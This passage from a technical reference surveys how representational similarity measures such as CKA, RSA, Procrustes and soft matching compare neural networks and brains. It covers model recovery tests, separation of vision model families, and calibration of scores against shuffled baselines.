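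The first method was a linear encoding model, which fits a ridge regression, as Brain-Score does, and takes the median correlation over target units on held-out images. The correct architecture scored highest for most target layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers of VGG11, ResNet18 and CORnet-S. CORnet-S scored highest for some layers of ResNet18, and a researcher who trusted that result would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections. CKA ranked the correct architecture first for every target network. Some wrong candidates scored nearly as high, even when the correct one had weights identical to the target's, but the margins grew when CKA used all of the target's units.

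The margin also depended on the images. Han and colleagues measured it with an index, the difference between the matching candidate's score and the mean score of the others, divided by the sum of the two. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.2. For every target network, the index was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of texture and noise. This was true even in early layers, although Brain-Score uses texture and noise images for the early visual areas. The texture set had 135 images and the others had at least 3,000, so the number of images may explain some of the difference.

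Neuroscientists rarely expect a candidate to match the brain in every detail. They are more likely to want to know whether the brain does something like convolution or something like attention. Han and colleagues therefore took three new targets, left their exact architectures off the list, and compared the scores of 12 convolutional networks with those of 14 vision Transformers:

| Target | Layers | No significant difference between the two classes: CKA | No significant difference: regression |
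|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet34 | 18 | 7 | 6 |
| ViT-L/16, a Transformer | 24 | 7 | 1 |

A significant difference between class averages is an easy test to pass. The scores of individual networks overlapped in almost every layer, so a researcher who tried one network of each class could easily have picked the wrong class.

### Error bars for noisy data

Real experiments use a limited number of people and pictures, so one model's lead over another may depend on which ones were included. In *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) developed statistical tests for RSA that account for both sources of chance. They checked the tests on data simulated from layers of deep networks, where the correct model was known.

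The usual approach is to bootstrap, which means drawing new samples from the data with replacement and seeing how much the result varies. Resampling people gives a variance B₁ and resampling stimuli gives B₂. Each of these also contains the variance due to measurement noise. Resampling both at once gives B₁₂, in which the noise counts three times. The correct total, with the noise counted once, is approximately

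2(B₁ + B₂) − B₁₂

If people, stimuli and noise each contribute a variance of 1, then B₁ and B₂ are both 2 and B₁₂ is 5. The formula gives the correct variance of 3, while the uncorrected 5 would make real differences harder to detect. For models with adjustable weights, Schütt and colleagues also fit the weights on some people and stimuli and test them on others, so that fitting noise doesn't improve a model's score.

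In the simulations, the corrected formula came closer to the true variance than the uncorrected one. Tests on small samples drawn from recordings of mouse and human brains also confirmed that conclusions from a sample held for the whole dataset. But correct error bars don't guarantee that the right model will score highest. Avitan and Golan (2025) point out in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* that, for models with adjustable weights, the simulations tested whether the statistics were well calibrated, but not how often the model that generated the data would be identified at realistic noise levels.

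### Twenty vision models and 4.5 million judgments

Avitan and Golan measured that rate for human behaviour using 4.5 million choices from a public dataset called THINGS. For each choice, a participant saw three photographs from a set of 1,854 photographs of objects and picked the odd one out.

A network predicts the choice from its last hidden layer. The method multiplies the representation matrix X by a matrix of weights W and takes inner products between inputs:

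S = (XW)(XW)ᵀ

If pictures b and c are the most similar pair, picture a is the likely odd one out. Its probability is

exp(S_bc / T) / [exp(S_ab / T) + exp(S_ac / T) + exp(S_bc / T)]

where T sets how random the choices are. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0 and T is 1, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. When W is the identity matrix, the network's original similarities make the prediction. Researchers usually fit W to the human choices instead, because the predictions are then much better. With one row and one column per unit, W can stretch, shrink and mix the units in any way.

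Each simulated experiment had four steps:

1. Fit W for one of 20 vision networks to the human data. This network is the generator.
2. Set T so that the generator's choices are as variable as people's. In the human data, one person's choice matches the majority of the others 67.8 percent of the time.
3. Draw one choice at random for each of a new set of triplets, according to the generator's probabilities.
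4. Fit a new W for each of the 20 networks, including the generator, to these artificial choices, and compare their accuracy on triplets of pictures that the fit did not use.

Recovery succeeds if the generator has the highest accuracy. Avitan and Golan ran 600 experiments for each of 18 dataset sizes. They recovered the generator less than 20 percent of the time with a few thousand training triplets, and less than half the time with about 100,000. The rate levelled off below 80 percent, even with 4.2 million triplets.

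Reducing every network to its 500 largest principal components, so that all the matrices were the same size, did not improve recovery. Differences in the number of units, and so in the number of weights to fit, therefore don't explain the errors. Adding ten more networks to the list lowered the plateau to about 70 percent.

In the larger set, Avitan and Golan also counted a result as correct if the winner belonged to the same broad class as the generator. With three classes of training objective (labelled images, unlabelled images, and images with captions), the winner was in the right class 72 to 74 percent of the time. With two classes of architecture, convolutional networks and vision Transformers, it was in the right class about 70 percent of the time, compared with roughly 50 percent for guessing. Even with millions of choices, the winning network does not reliably show how the generator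 was built or trained.

### Why a network can lose at predicting itself

The errors were systematic. A ResNet-50 that OpenAI trained to match images with captions (CLIP) often ranked first when another network had generated the data. Four of the 20 networks had an average rank worse than second on data they had generated.

A network can lose in this way because the generator is the network after fitting to human judgments, while the candidate starts from the network's original activations and has to relearn the fit from noisy choices. Avitan and Golan measured how far the human fit had moved each network by comparing its distances between pictures before and after fitting. A shift of 0 means the two sets of distances correlate perfectly.

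| Network | Accuracy on human choices, original similarities | Accuracy, fitted W | Shift | Effective dimensions after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 47.8% | 59.6% | 0.17 | 16 |
| ViT-L/16 | 53.7% | 59.3% | 0.21 | 50 |
| NASNet Large | 38.0% | 51.1% | 0.52 | 118 |
| EfficientNet B7 | 40.9% | 52.5% | 0.55 | 218 |
| Inception-ResNet-V2 | 36.9% | 50.7% | 0.62 | 53 |

The last three networks in the table were among those the method often failed to recover. Fitting had moved all 20 networks towards the same human-like geometry, so their simulated choices resembled each other more than the original networks did. CLIP was already close to that geometry and needed little change. The fitting procedure probably added to CLIP's advantage, because it penalises a W that changes the original geometry. This penalty affects CLIP little, but it makes the correct W harder to reach for a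 network whose geometry has to change a lot.

Effective dimensionality is the number of directions that contribute substantially to a representation's variance. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, it is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

For the small networks from the start of this reference, the number of effective dimensions is 2 for X = (a, b), whose patterns have equal variance, and 100/82, or about 1.2, for Y = (3a, b). If a generator has many effective dimensions, its choices depend on many directions. A candidate then has to estimate more of W accurately to predict those choices, and each choice between three pictures provides very little information.

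Avitan and Golan tested these explanations with a regression that predicted the generator's lead in accuracy over each rival, across 11,400 comparisons. The lead was smaller if fitting had moved the generator further (a standardised coefficient of −0.23) and if the fitted generator had more effective dimensions (−0.46). It was larger if fitting had moved the rival further (0.50). The comparisons involve only 20 networks, so they are weaker evidence than 11,400 independent comparisons would be. The result for dimensionality also depends on the measure used, since another estimate, intrinsic dimensionality, had no significant effect. The effect of the shift caused by fitting was significant in both analyses.

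The number of pictures may also contribute to the plateau. Each fit uses only about 990 different pictures, however many triplets there are, and most of the networks have more units than that, so some of W's effects on new pictures can't be learned from the training pictures. This can't be the main cause, though, because recovery was no better with 500 components, which is fewer than the number of pictures.

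### Accuracy against identification

A more restricted W reduces the errors but predicts people less well. The table averages the published accuracies over the 20 networks. Guessing would give an accuracy of 33.3 percent.

| What the fit may adjust | Mean accuracy on human choices | Worst to best network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.2% | 36.9–53.7% |
| One weight per unit | 49.4% | 39.9–55.8% |
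| 30 weighted sums of the units | 55.7% | 51.2–59.4% |
| The full matrix | 55.5% | 50.7–59.6% |

Fitting the full matrix raises average accuracy by 12 points and roughly halves the gap between the best and worst networks. Recovery of the right model falls as the fit becomes more flexible. A researcher who looked only at predictive accuracy would prefer a flexible fit and so have the least chance of finding the right model. Thirty weighted sums already provide all of the gain in average accuracy, so using more only makes the fit more flexible.

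Avitan and Golan still favor some fitting, since even a good model of human vision is unlikely to match people's similarity judgments without any adjustment. They suggest restricting the weights in ways that have some justification, such as basing the limits on how much individual people differ, or forbidding negative values so that features can't cancel each other. Their other main suggestion is to choose stimuli on which the models disagree.

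### Faces that make the models disagree

Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, with six networks that share the VGG-16 architecture but learned different tasks. Two learned to identify people, one from photographs and the other from computer-generated faces. Two learned to compress and reconstruct images from the same two sources. One learned to infer the shape, texture, pose and lighting behind a generated face (inverse rendering), and one learned to classify ordinary objects. They used the distance between a network's activations for two faces, with no fitted weights, as its prediction of how different the faces will look to people.

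To design a set of 72 pairs of faces, Guo and colleagues trained several copies of each network from different seeds. One copy stood in for the human participant. They then computed a margin x: how well a second copy of the same network predicted the first, minus how well the best rival did, both as correlations. A search procedure adjusted the faces to maximise the average of

−exp(−10x)

over all networks and layers. If a rival is ahead by 0.1, the value is −2.7, and if the right network is ahead by 0.3, it is −0.05. The search therefore works mostly on the cases where it would still pick the wrong network. Further constraints kept the images looking like faces.

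The researchers tested recovery with a third copy of each network as the generator and added varying amounts of noise. They used generated faces seen from the front, generated faces in varied poses, and photorealistic faces from the image generator StyleGAN3. With all three kinds, recovery was higher for the optimised sets than for randomly chosen faces. The comparison somewhat favours the optimised sets, because the researchers made 36 of each kind and kept 12 partly for their high recovery rates, but did not select the random sets this way.

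The judgments of 864 people provide a separate check. For the two kinds of generated face, the number of pairs of networks whose fit to the judgments differed significantly, out of 15 possible pairs, was:

| Faces | Random sets | Optimised sets |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, seen from the front | 0 | 9 |
| Generated, in varied poses | 7 | 14 |

Varying the pose helped even without optimisation, perhaps because it changes the pixels greatly but not the person's identity. Random sets of photorealistic faces were enough to rank the network trained to identify people from photographs above all five others.

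Optimised stimuli make the ranking of models clearer, but that ranking may not hold for other kinds of stimuli. The inverse-rendering network and the network trained to reconstruct photographs did best on generated faces in varied poses, but both fell behind on photorealistic faces. A researcher who had used only one kind of face would have drawn a confident conclusion that was wrong for the other kind.

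### A simulated zebrafish

In the tests so far, people drew up the list of candidates. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) instead had a search program write the candidates and checked whether it would find the known mechanism. Their target was a simulation of a larval zebrafish that sees moving stripes and swims along with them. The circuit has 36 units in three stages, and every connection is known. The early stage responds to motion in front of each eye, the middle stage combines the two eyes' signals, and the last stage controls swimming and turning.

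Lueckmann and colleagues gave the true circuit its own past activity but not the visual input, and had it predict the next 256 time steps. Its predictions were worse than assuming that every unit stays at its last value, because its activity decayed to rest without visual input, whereas the stripes kept driving activity in the simulated fish. Model selection on these data would therefore have rejected the correct model. When the circuit also received the visual input, its error fell to the limit of the computer's precision.

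They then used a language model to write programs that predict the activity, test them, and revise the most promising ones, up to 500 programs in all. The fish saw four combinations of motion in the two eyes. The search used three, and the fourth was only for testing. On new stretches of the three familiar combinations, the best program had almost ten times less error than standard forecasting methods, but it did much worse on the fourth. It also relied on connections among the middle units, which don't exist in the circuit, and largely missed the connections from the early stage that drive those units.

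A second search received the wiring diagram, which shows which units connect but not the strength of each connection or its sign (whether it excites or inhibits). The best program from this search did far better on the unfamiliar combination, and its error in connection strength was more than 30 times smaller. Part of this improvement came directly from the instructions, which stated that the middle units do not depend on their own past activity and so ruled out the first program's main mistake. The search still had to find the signs and strengths, and it recovered their pattern closely.

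The test used one unfamiliar condition in a small, noise-free simulation in which every unit was visible, so it doesn't show how much a wiring diagram would help with real recordings. In this simulation, however, ranking the candidates by test accuracy led to the wrong conclusion about the mechanism, and a new kind of stimulus revealed the error.

### When the true model is not on the list

Most recovery tests are easier than a real comparison with a brain, because the model that generated the data is among the candidates, whereas no candidate network is a brain. Avitan and Golan accept this, and call recovery from a closed list a necessary but insufficient criterion. If a method often misses the generator when it is on the list, it deserves little trust when the generator is absent. Success is harder to interpret, especially for methods without fitting. In their simulations, an unfitted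 model makes the same predictions as a candidate as it did when generating the data, so only random variation in the choices can make another candidate score higher. A high recovery rate without fitting therefore doesn't show that unfitted similarities would find the best available approximation to a brain.

Han and colleagues' results suggest that a measure that is better at identifying an exact match may be worse at identifying a related architecture. CKA made no errors when the correct architecture was among the candidates, while regression made several. When the correct architecture was removed, regression separated convolutional networks from Transformers in 44 of the 54 target layers and CKA in 39. The difference is small and rests on three targets, but it gives reason to doubt that the method with the best recovery rate is also the best for comparing imperfect models.

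Confusing two candidates also does little harm if they are nearly identical after fitting, and a longer list will contain more such pairs. But many of the errors made with the flexible fit to human judgments confused models with different architectures or training objectives. Those errors matter to someone who wants to infer how human vision works from the best-fitting model, though they matter little to someone who only wants accurate predictions, say for a brain-computer interface.

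When the true model is missing from the candidates, there is also no general ground truth about which candidate is closest to the brain. A high score doesn't establish which one is, since Han and colleagues found that AlexNet predicted macaque recordings at least as well as it predicted another AlexNet.

The gap between the best candidate's score and the limit set by people's agreement with one another is more informative. On a transformed correlation scale, Guo and colleagues found that for faces seen from the front, this gap was 0.14 with random faces and 0.25 with optimised ones. For varied poses, it was about 0.5 with either. Gaps this large show that all six networks miss something that people's judgments share.

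## Vision model families sorted by architecture and training

To find out whether the visual cortex works more like a convolutional network or a Transformer, researchers need a measure that can tell the two apart. *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested four measures for this ability on 35 published vision networks. *A Data-Driven Typology of Vision Models from Integrated Representational Metrics* (2025), by the same team, used the same networks, added three measures and fused all seven into one. The test relies only on knowing each network's architecture and type of training, so it can use networks that were not trained for testing measures.

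Supervised networks learn from labelled photographs. Self-supervised networks learn from the photographs alone, for example by producing similar activations for two altered versions of a picture, or by filling in hidden patches. The 35 networks form six families:

| Family | Networks | What varies within the family |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, supervised | 14 (AlexNet, eight VGGs, five ResNets) | Design and depth |
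| Convolutional, self-supervised | 4 (all ResNet-50) | Training method |
| Transformer, supervised | 4 | Size of the network or of its image patches |
| Transformer, self-supervised | 5 | Training method and size |
| ConvNeXt, supervised | 4 | Size |
| Swin, supervised | 4 | Size |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional design that borrows from Transformers, and Swin is a Transformer that works on local windows, much as convolutions do. All 35 networks learned from the same ImageNet photographs, so differences between families can't come from the training images. The main comparisons use the last hidden layer and 50,000 test photographs.

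### Soft matching

RSA, Procrustes and linear predictivity were three of the four measures in the first study. The fourth, soft matching, compares individual units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, designed it to ignore the order of the units but not a rotation. If two layers have the same number of units, it pairs them off so that the average correlation between partners is as high as possible. If the widths differ, units can split their weight among several partners. Each of the p units in X gives away a total weight of 1/p, each of the q units in Y receives 1/q, and the score is

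soft matching(X, Y) = max over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ · corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the weight that unit i gives to unit j. The limits on the weights matter because a very wide layer would look similar to almost anything if every unit could simply take its best partner.

For the small networks from the start of this reference, soft matching gives (a, b) and (3a, b) a score of 1, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of a unit's activations. The single unit 3a scores 0.5 with (3a, b), because half its weight must go to b. If we rotate (a, b) into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the soft matching score between the old and new units is 0.71, while the two layers are identical under CKA and Procrustes.

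Khosla and Williams also found that rotating the units of one trained network lowered its similarity score with another network. This happened across seeds, two architectures and two training datasets, so the roles of individual units are partly reproducible.

### Three ways to score separation

D-prime comes from signal detection theory. It divides the gap between the average similarity within a family and the average similarity between families by the typical spread of the scores:

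d′ = (mean within − mean between) / √((variance within + variance between) / 2)

Suppose families A and B have three networks each. The pairwise similarities are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 within A, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 within B. Each network has similarities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 with the three networks in the other family. All three sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.082, so d′ is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.082, or 3.7, for A and (0.6 − 0.5)/0.082, or 1.2, for B. Wu and colleagues average these two values, which gives 2.4. By convention, a value above 2 means strong separation, but the networks in B are hardly closer to each other than to those in A.

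The silhouette coefficient compares each network's average distance to its own family (u) with its average distance to the other family (v). Each network's value is (v − u) divided by the larger of u and v, and the coefficient is the average of these values. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that networks lie on the border between families. If distance is 1 minus similarity, the coefficient in the example is 0.40.

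ROC-AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the share of comparisons in which a within-family pair scores higher than a between-family pair, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 at chance and 0.89 in the example.

Of the three, only ROC-AUC depends solely on the order of the scores, so it is the safest for comparing measures with different scales. Lowering every similarity in the example by 0.3 would leave d′ and ROC-AUC unchanged but reduce the silhouette coefficient from 0.40 to 0.25. Squaring every score would change both d′ and the silhouette coefficient.

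### Which measures separate the families

A dash means that the study did not include the measure.

| Measure | d′, first study | Silhouette, first study | ROC-AUC, first study | d′, second study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.56 | 0.926 | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | – | – | – | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 | 0.29 | 0.899 | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 3.03 | 0.21 | 0.898 | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | 2.02 | 0.13 | 0.814 | 2.09 |
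| PWCCA | – | – | – | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | – | – | – | 1.02 |

In the first study, RSA ranks first and linear predictivity last on all three scores. The order in between is less certain, because soft matching clearly beats Procrustes on d′ but by only 0.0015 on ROC-AUC. RSA's silhouette coefficient is nearly twice that of soft matching, but part of that gap may reflect the scale of the scores, since correlations between single units tend to be low even for similar networks.

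Wu and colleagues conclude that measures separate the families better when they allow less freedom in aligning two representations. The results for soft matching, Procrustes and linear predictivity, which allow progressively more freedom, fit this conclusion. It doesn't explain why linear CKA, which ignores rotations just as Procrustes does, separates the families better than both Procrustes and soft matching. This may be because the families differ most in the strongest directions of variation, which dominate CKA.

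The families are also small and uneven in size. Four of them have four networks each, so each of their within-family averages comes from only six pairs. Of the 125 within-family pairs, 91 are pairs of supervised convolutional networks, so these pairs would dominate any score that pools all the pairs.

### Fusing seven measures into one graph

In the second study, Wu and colleagues combined the measures using Similarity Network Fusion, a method that biologists developed to merge different kinds of molecular data about the same patients or cells. It has four steps:

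1. For each measure, turn the similarities into a graph whose links are strong between close networks and fade quickly with distance.
2. Make a second version of each graph that keeps only the links from each network to its five nearest neighbours.
3. Update each measure's graph several times. The new link between networks i and j is a weighted average of the links that the other measures give between i's neighbours and j's neighbours.
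4. Average the updated graphs.

A link that appears under several measures becomes stronger, and a weak link that appears under only one tends to disappear. The fused graph reaches a d′ of 11.84, three times that of RSA. But the first three steps also push weak links towards zero, which reduces the spread among between-family pairs and raises d′ even without new information. Wu and colleagues score the fused graph by d′, the silhouette coefficient and a ratio of average similarities, all of which depend on scale. Applying the same sharpening to RSA alone, or comparing ROC-AUC, would show how much the other measures contribute.

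Brain recordings, where the expected groups are anatomical, provide better evidence for fusion. The fused graph was more accurate than any single measure at matching the same visual areas across people and at recovering the known order of areas along the ventral stream (the pathway for object recognition).

The fused graph also groups the networks differently, placing self-supervised ResNets closer to self-supervised Transformers than to supervised ResNets. The masked autoencoders, which are Transformers trained to fill in hidden patches, are an exception. They cluster with the supervised networks ConvNeXt and Swin, although Wu and colleagues describe all the self-supervised networks as a single cluster. The self-supervised clusters also changed when the test images came from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

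Wu and colleagues' argument is partly circular. They prefer the fused graph because it separates six families defined by architecture and training, then use it to argue that these family labels are a poor guide to how the networks represent images.

### Trained networks and behaviour

Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* that differences in behaviour matter more than differences in origin. Two of them also worked on both family studies. The team compared 19 vision models, including untrained versions of several architectures, on 20 datasets. Seventeen of the datasets contain altered pictures of familiar objects, such as sketches, silhouettes and images with noise, and three pose new tasks with textures, flowers and faces.

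For each dataset, they trained a linear classifier on each network's activations and compared the classifiers' answers in nine ways. One of these, Cohen's κ, corrects agreement for chance. Two networks that each get 80 percent of images right would by chance both be right or both be wrong on 68 percent of them. If the actual figure is 84 percent, κ is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

| Measure | d′, trained against untrained | Correlation with behavioural similarity |
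|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 3.73 | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | – | 0.66 |
| RSA | – | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.57 | 0.22 |

Dashes mark values the study's text doesn't state. Linear predictivity does badly at the first task because regression can accurately predict an untrained network's activations from a trained network's.

Soft matching was best at separating convolutional networks from Transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. Differences in layer width between the architectures probably don't explain this, because the similarities hardly changed when Bo and colleagues compared 768 randomly chosen units from every network. The 1.61 isn't comparable with the 3.59 in the family studies, because Bo and colleagues used different networks and images and counted only pairs of convolutional networks as within-group pairs.

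The behavioural measures barely distinguished the two architectures. The best had a d′ of 0.61 for architecture, while even the worst had 1.68 for separating trained from untrained networks. If behaviour is the standard, soft matching's success at separating architectures is little reason to prefer it.

The untrained networks probably account for much of the correlations with behaviour. Behaviour separates them sharply from the trained networks, and so do Procrustes, CKA and RSA. This shared separation could produce a high correlation even if these measures ranked the trained networks poorly. Repeating the analysis with only well-trained networks would test this, along with Yamins and Nayebi's prediction that regression would then do better.

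The choice of images matters too. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) compared 64 trained vision models using CKA. On datasets limited to one domain, such as flowers, models with similar representations also had similar accuracy. On ImageNet the relation was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations.

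### When failing to separate is correct

A family label describes a network's architecture and training, but networks from different families can learn the same representation. In that case, a measure should not separate the families, and one that does has picked up something irrelevant. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion rests on human intuition and that families may converge. In the second study, they add that linear predictivity may separate families poorly because most vision networks make the same information available to a linear readout, but they leave the question open.

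Other studies give reasons to doubt the labels. Ciernik and colleagues found that their models clustered by training objective, but not obviously by architecture or size. Their collection confounds objective with training data, because none of the models trained on captioned images was trained on ImageNet. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem. "Self-supervised" may also be too broad a label. Gwilliam and Shrivastava (2022), in *Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised*, compared six self-supervised ResNet-50s and found similar representations in most layers but large differences in the last layer, which the family studies mainly use.

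Whether supervised and self-supervised networks differ at all depends partly on the measure. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, stitched a supervised network and one trained with SimCLR, a self-supervised method, in both directions, and the loss in performance was too small to distinguish them. By CKA, the same two networks differed more than networks trained from different random seeds do. Yet *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021), also using CKA, found that the two kinds of network had highly similar representations at matching depths when it compared activations taken after each shortcut connection. Using the supervised and self-supervised labels to judge the measures assumes that the two kinds of network differ, which is still in dispute.

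A measure can also easily get a high separation score for the wrong reason. A rule that gave 1 to networks from the same family and 0 to all others would score perfectly without using the activations at all. Real measures could come close to this by responding to layer width or to how the activations were extracted, both of which vary with the family. For Transformers, Wu and colleagues averaged the activations over image patches and left out the special token, a choice that greatly changed some scores for language models in ReSi.

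ReSi controls much more than the family studies do, because its groups differ in only one training factor. The 35 vision networks were each downloaded as a single copy, and their designs and training procedures differ in many ways at once. Bo and colleagues' behavioural results suggest that a split by architecture might not have passed ReSi's check for differences in behaviour. The family studies have the advantage of using networks that researchers compare with brains.

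The collection contains a small controlled design of six networks, in which a ResNet-50 and a Transformer (ViT-B/16) each come in a supervised version and two self-supervised versions, DINO and MoCo. For each measure, one could check whether the DINO ResNet is closer to the DINO Transformer or to the supervised ResNet. The result would show whether the measure responds more to training or to architecture, which an average over six families can't show, though neither answer is the correct one. Distinguishing either effect from variation between training runs would require several seeds of each network.

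## Calibrating the score with unrelated representations and with inputs of known arrangement

Even if a measure ranks all pairs of networks correctly by similarity, a reader may not be able to tell whether a score of 0.87 is high. To judge that, the reader needs reference scores, such as the score of two unrelated representations. That score is often well above zero. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) notes that measures with a nominal range of 0 to 1 often have a higher minimum in practice.

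### Where zero lies

The networks X = (a, b) and Y = (3a, b) from the start of this reference have a linear CKA of 0.78. Suppose we now shuffle the rows of Y, so that X's response to one input stands next to Y's response to another. This leaves both representations intact but destroys the relation between them. Four inputs have 24 possible orders, including the original one. With c = (1, −1, −1, 1) as the third pattern, every order makes Y's two units follow two of the patterns a, b and c, apart from a change of sign:

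| Y's units after shuffling | Number of orders | CKA with X |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow a or b | 8 | 0.78 |
| The strong unit follows a or b, the weak one follows c | 8 | 0.70 |
| The strong unit follows c | 8 | 0.08 |

The average is 0.52, and a third of the orders reach 0.78. So with four inputs, a CKA of 0.78 is no evidence that X and Y are related. The CKA of 0.99 between Y and Z is no evidence that they are related either, because it also occurs in a third of the orders.

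Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA over all orders:

average shuffled CKA = √(r_X · r_Y) / (n − 1)

Here r is the effective dimensionality defined earlier, which is 2 for X and 1.22 for Y. For Gaussian noise with n inputs and d units, r is roughly nd/(n + d), so the formula gives about d/(n + d). With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated layers of noise should score about 0.09 with 100 units each, 0.5 with 1,000 and 0.89 with 8,000.

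Gröger, Wen and Brbić call this the width confounder in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Real activations have fewer effective dimensions than noise, so their floor is lower, but it still rises with width. Width can also inflate the score between related representations. In one of the paper's examples, CKA would be 0.25 with unlimited inputs, but with a fixed number of inputs it approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

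Their simulations with unrelated noise show that the floor depends on the measure:

| Measure | Score of unrelated representations |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA, Procrustes | Rises with the ratio of units to inputs |
| Mean CCA | Peaks when units and inputs are equally numerous, then falls |
| PWCCA | Close to its maximum once there are as many units as inputs |
| SVCCA | Changes little with width |
| RSA | Close to 0 |
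| Overlap of the k nearest neighbours | k/(n − 1), whatever the width |

The neighbour overlap in the last row resembles Jaccard similarity, but it divides the number of shared neighbours by k instead of by the size of the two neighbour sets' union. With k = 10 and 1,024 inputs, the floor is only 0.01.

### From shuffles to a calibrated score

Gröger and colleagues use shuffling to give any bounded measure a common zero:

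1. Compute the real score s.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y and recompute the score. Repeat this K times, ideally at least 200.
3. Sort the real and shuffled scores together, and take the value 95 percent of the way up the list as the threshold τ.
4. Compute the p-value, which is one plus the number of shuffled scores at or above s, divided by K + 1.
5. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

Suppose two wide layers score 0.80, and 19 shuffles give scores between 0.52 and 0.60. In ascending order, the 19th of these 20 values is 0.60, so the calibrated score is (0.80 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.50, with p = 1/20. Two narrow layers score 0.70, but their highest shuffled score is 0.10, so their calibrated score is (0.70 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10) = 0.67, higher than that of the wide layers.

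Depth inflates scores too, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 chances of a high score, and two with 40 layers give 1,600. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by applying the same shuffle to all layers of one model, recomputing the scores for all pairs of layers and recording the maximum. They then compare the real maximum with the maxima from repeated shuffles. Calibrating each pair of layers separately doesn't solve the problem. In simulations with unrelated layers, the raw maximum rose as they added layers, while the calibrated one stayed level.

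The procedure assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if the representations are unrelated. Inputs that come in groups, such as several frames from one film, violate this assumption, so the shuffles must preserve the groups. The test is also easy to pass. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026), for example, uses 1,000 shuffles to check whether CKA between two communicating networks exceeds chance. A positive result means that the networks' responses to the same inputs are related, which could be true even of untrained networks, since their activations also depend on the input.

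### Do large models converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. Part of their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the models' size.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 pictures and their texts from Wikipedia. For each measure, they correlated the highest score over all layer pairs with the capability of the language model. (They tested Procrustes on a smaller set of 48 pairs.)

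| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw score | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a bias correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that capable models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The models are still related by the other measures, since CKA was significantly above chance for all 204 pairs. Calibration removed much of the growth with capability, but left a correlation of 0.45.

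Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the maximum score across layers can itself remove a trend. The layers with the most effective dimensions tend to set the threshold, and these need not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.30 and its threshold is 0.10, which gives a calibrated score of 0.22. A larger model's best score is 0.36, but one of its other layers has many effective dimensions and raises the threshold to 0.25. Its calibrated score is only 0.15, although its best match is closer. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between score and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the language model, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

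The fall in correlation for bias-corrected CKA, from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration, also needs an explanation. Shi and colleagues prove that this score averages exactly zero over all shuffles for any pair of layers, and their formula puts its typical size at about 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs. Subtracting a threshold based on such small values should hardly change how the models compare, unless their scores differ by only a few thousandths or a few shuffles give extreme values. Publishing the thresholds for this measure would help settle whether calibration removed an artefact or a real trend.

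Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on larger sets of inputs if k stays the same. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the change in scale. Ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs are the nearest 1 percent, but among a million they are the nearest 0.001 percent, so the comparison is much finer. When k grew in proportion to the number of inputs, the overlap stayed nearly stable. A neighbour score therefore means little unless the number of inputs is reported with it.

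Two networks can also agree on neighbours but disagree on distances simply because they were trained with different objectives. Shi and colleagues prove this for an idealised model in which two networks learn the same relations among inputs with different contrastive objectives, which pull related inputs together. With enough data, the networks agree on the order of all distances, but CKA stays below 1 because one network's distances are a nonlinear function of the other's.

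### Few neurons and noisy training data

Comparisons with brains have the opposite problem. Experimenters record only a small sample of the neurons in an area, and *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) shows that this makes CKA and CCA underestimate the similarity between a model and the whole population.

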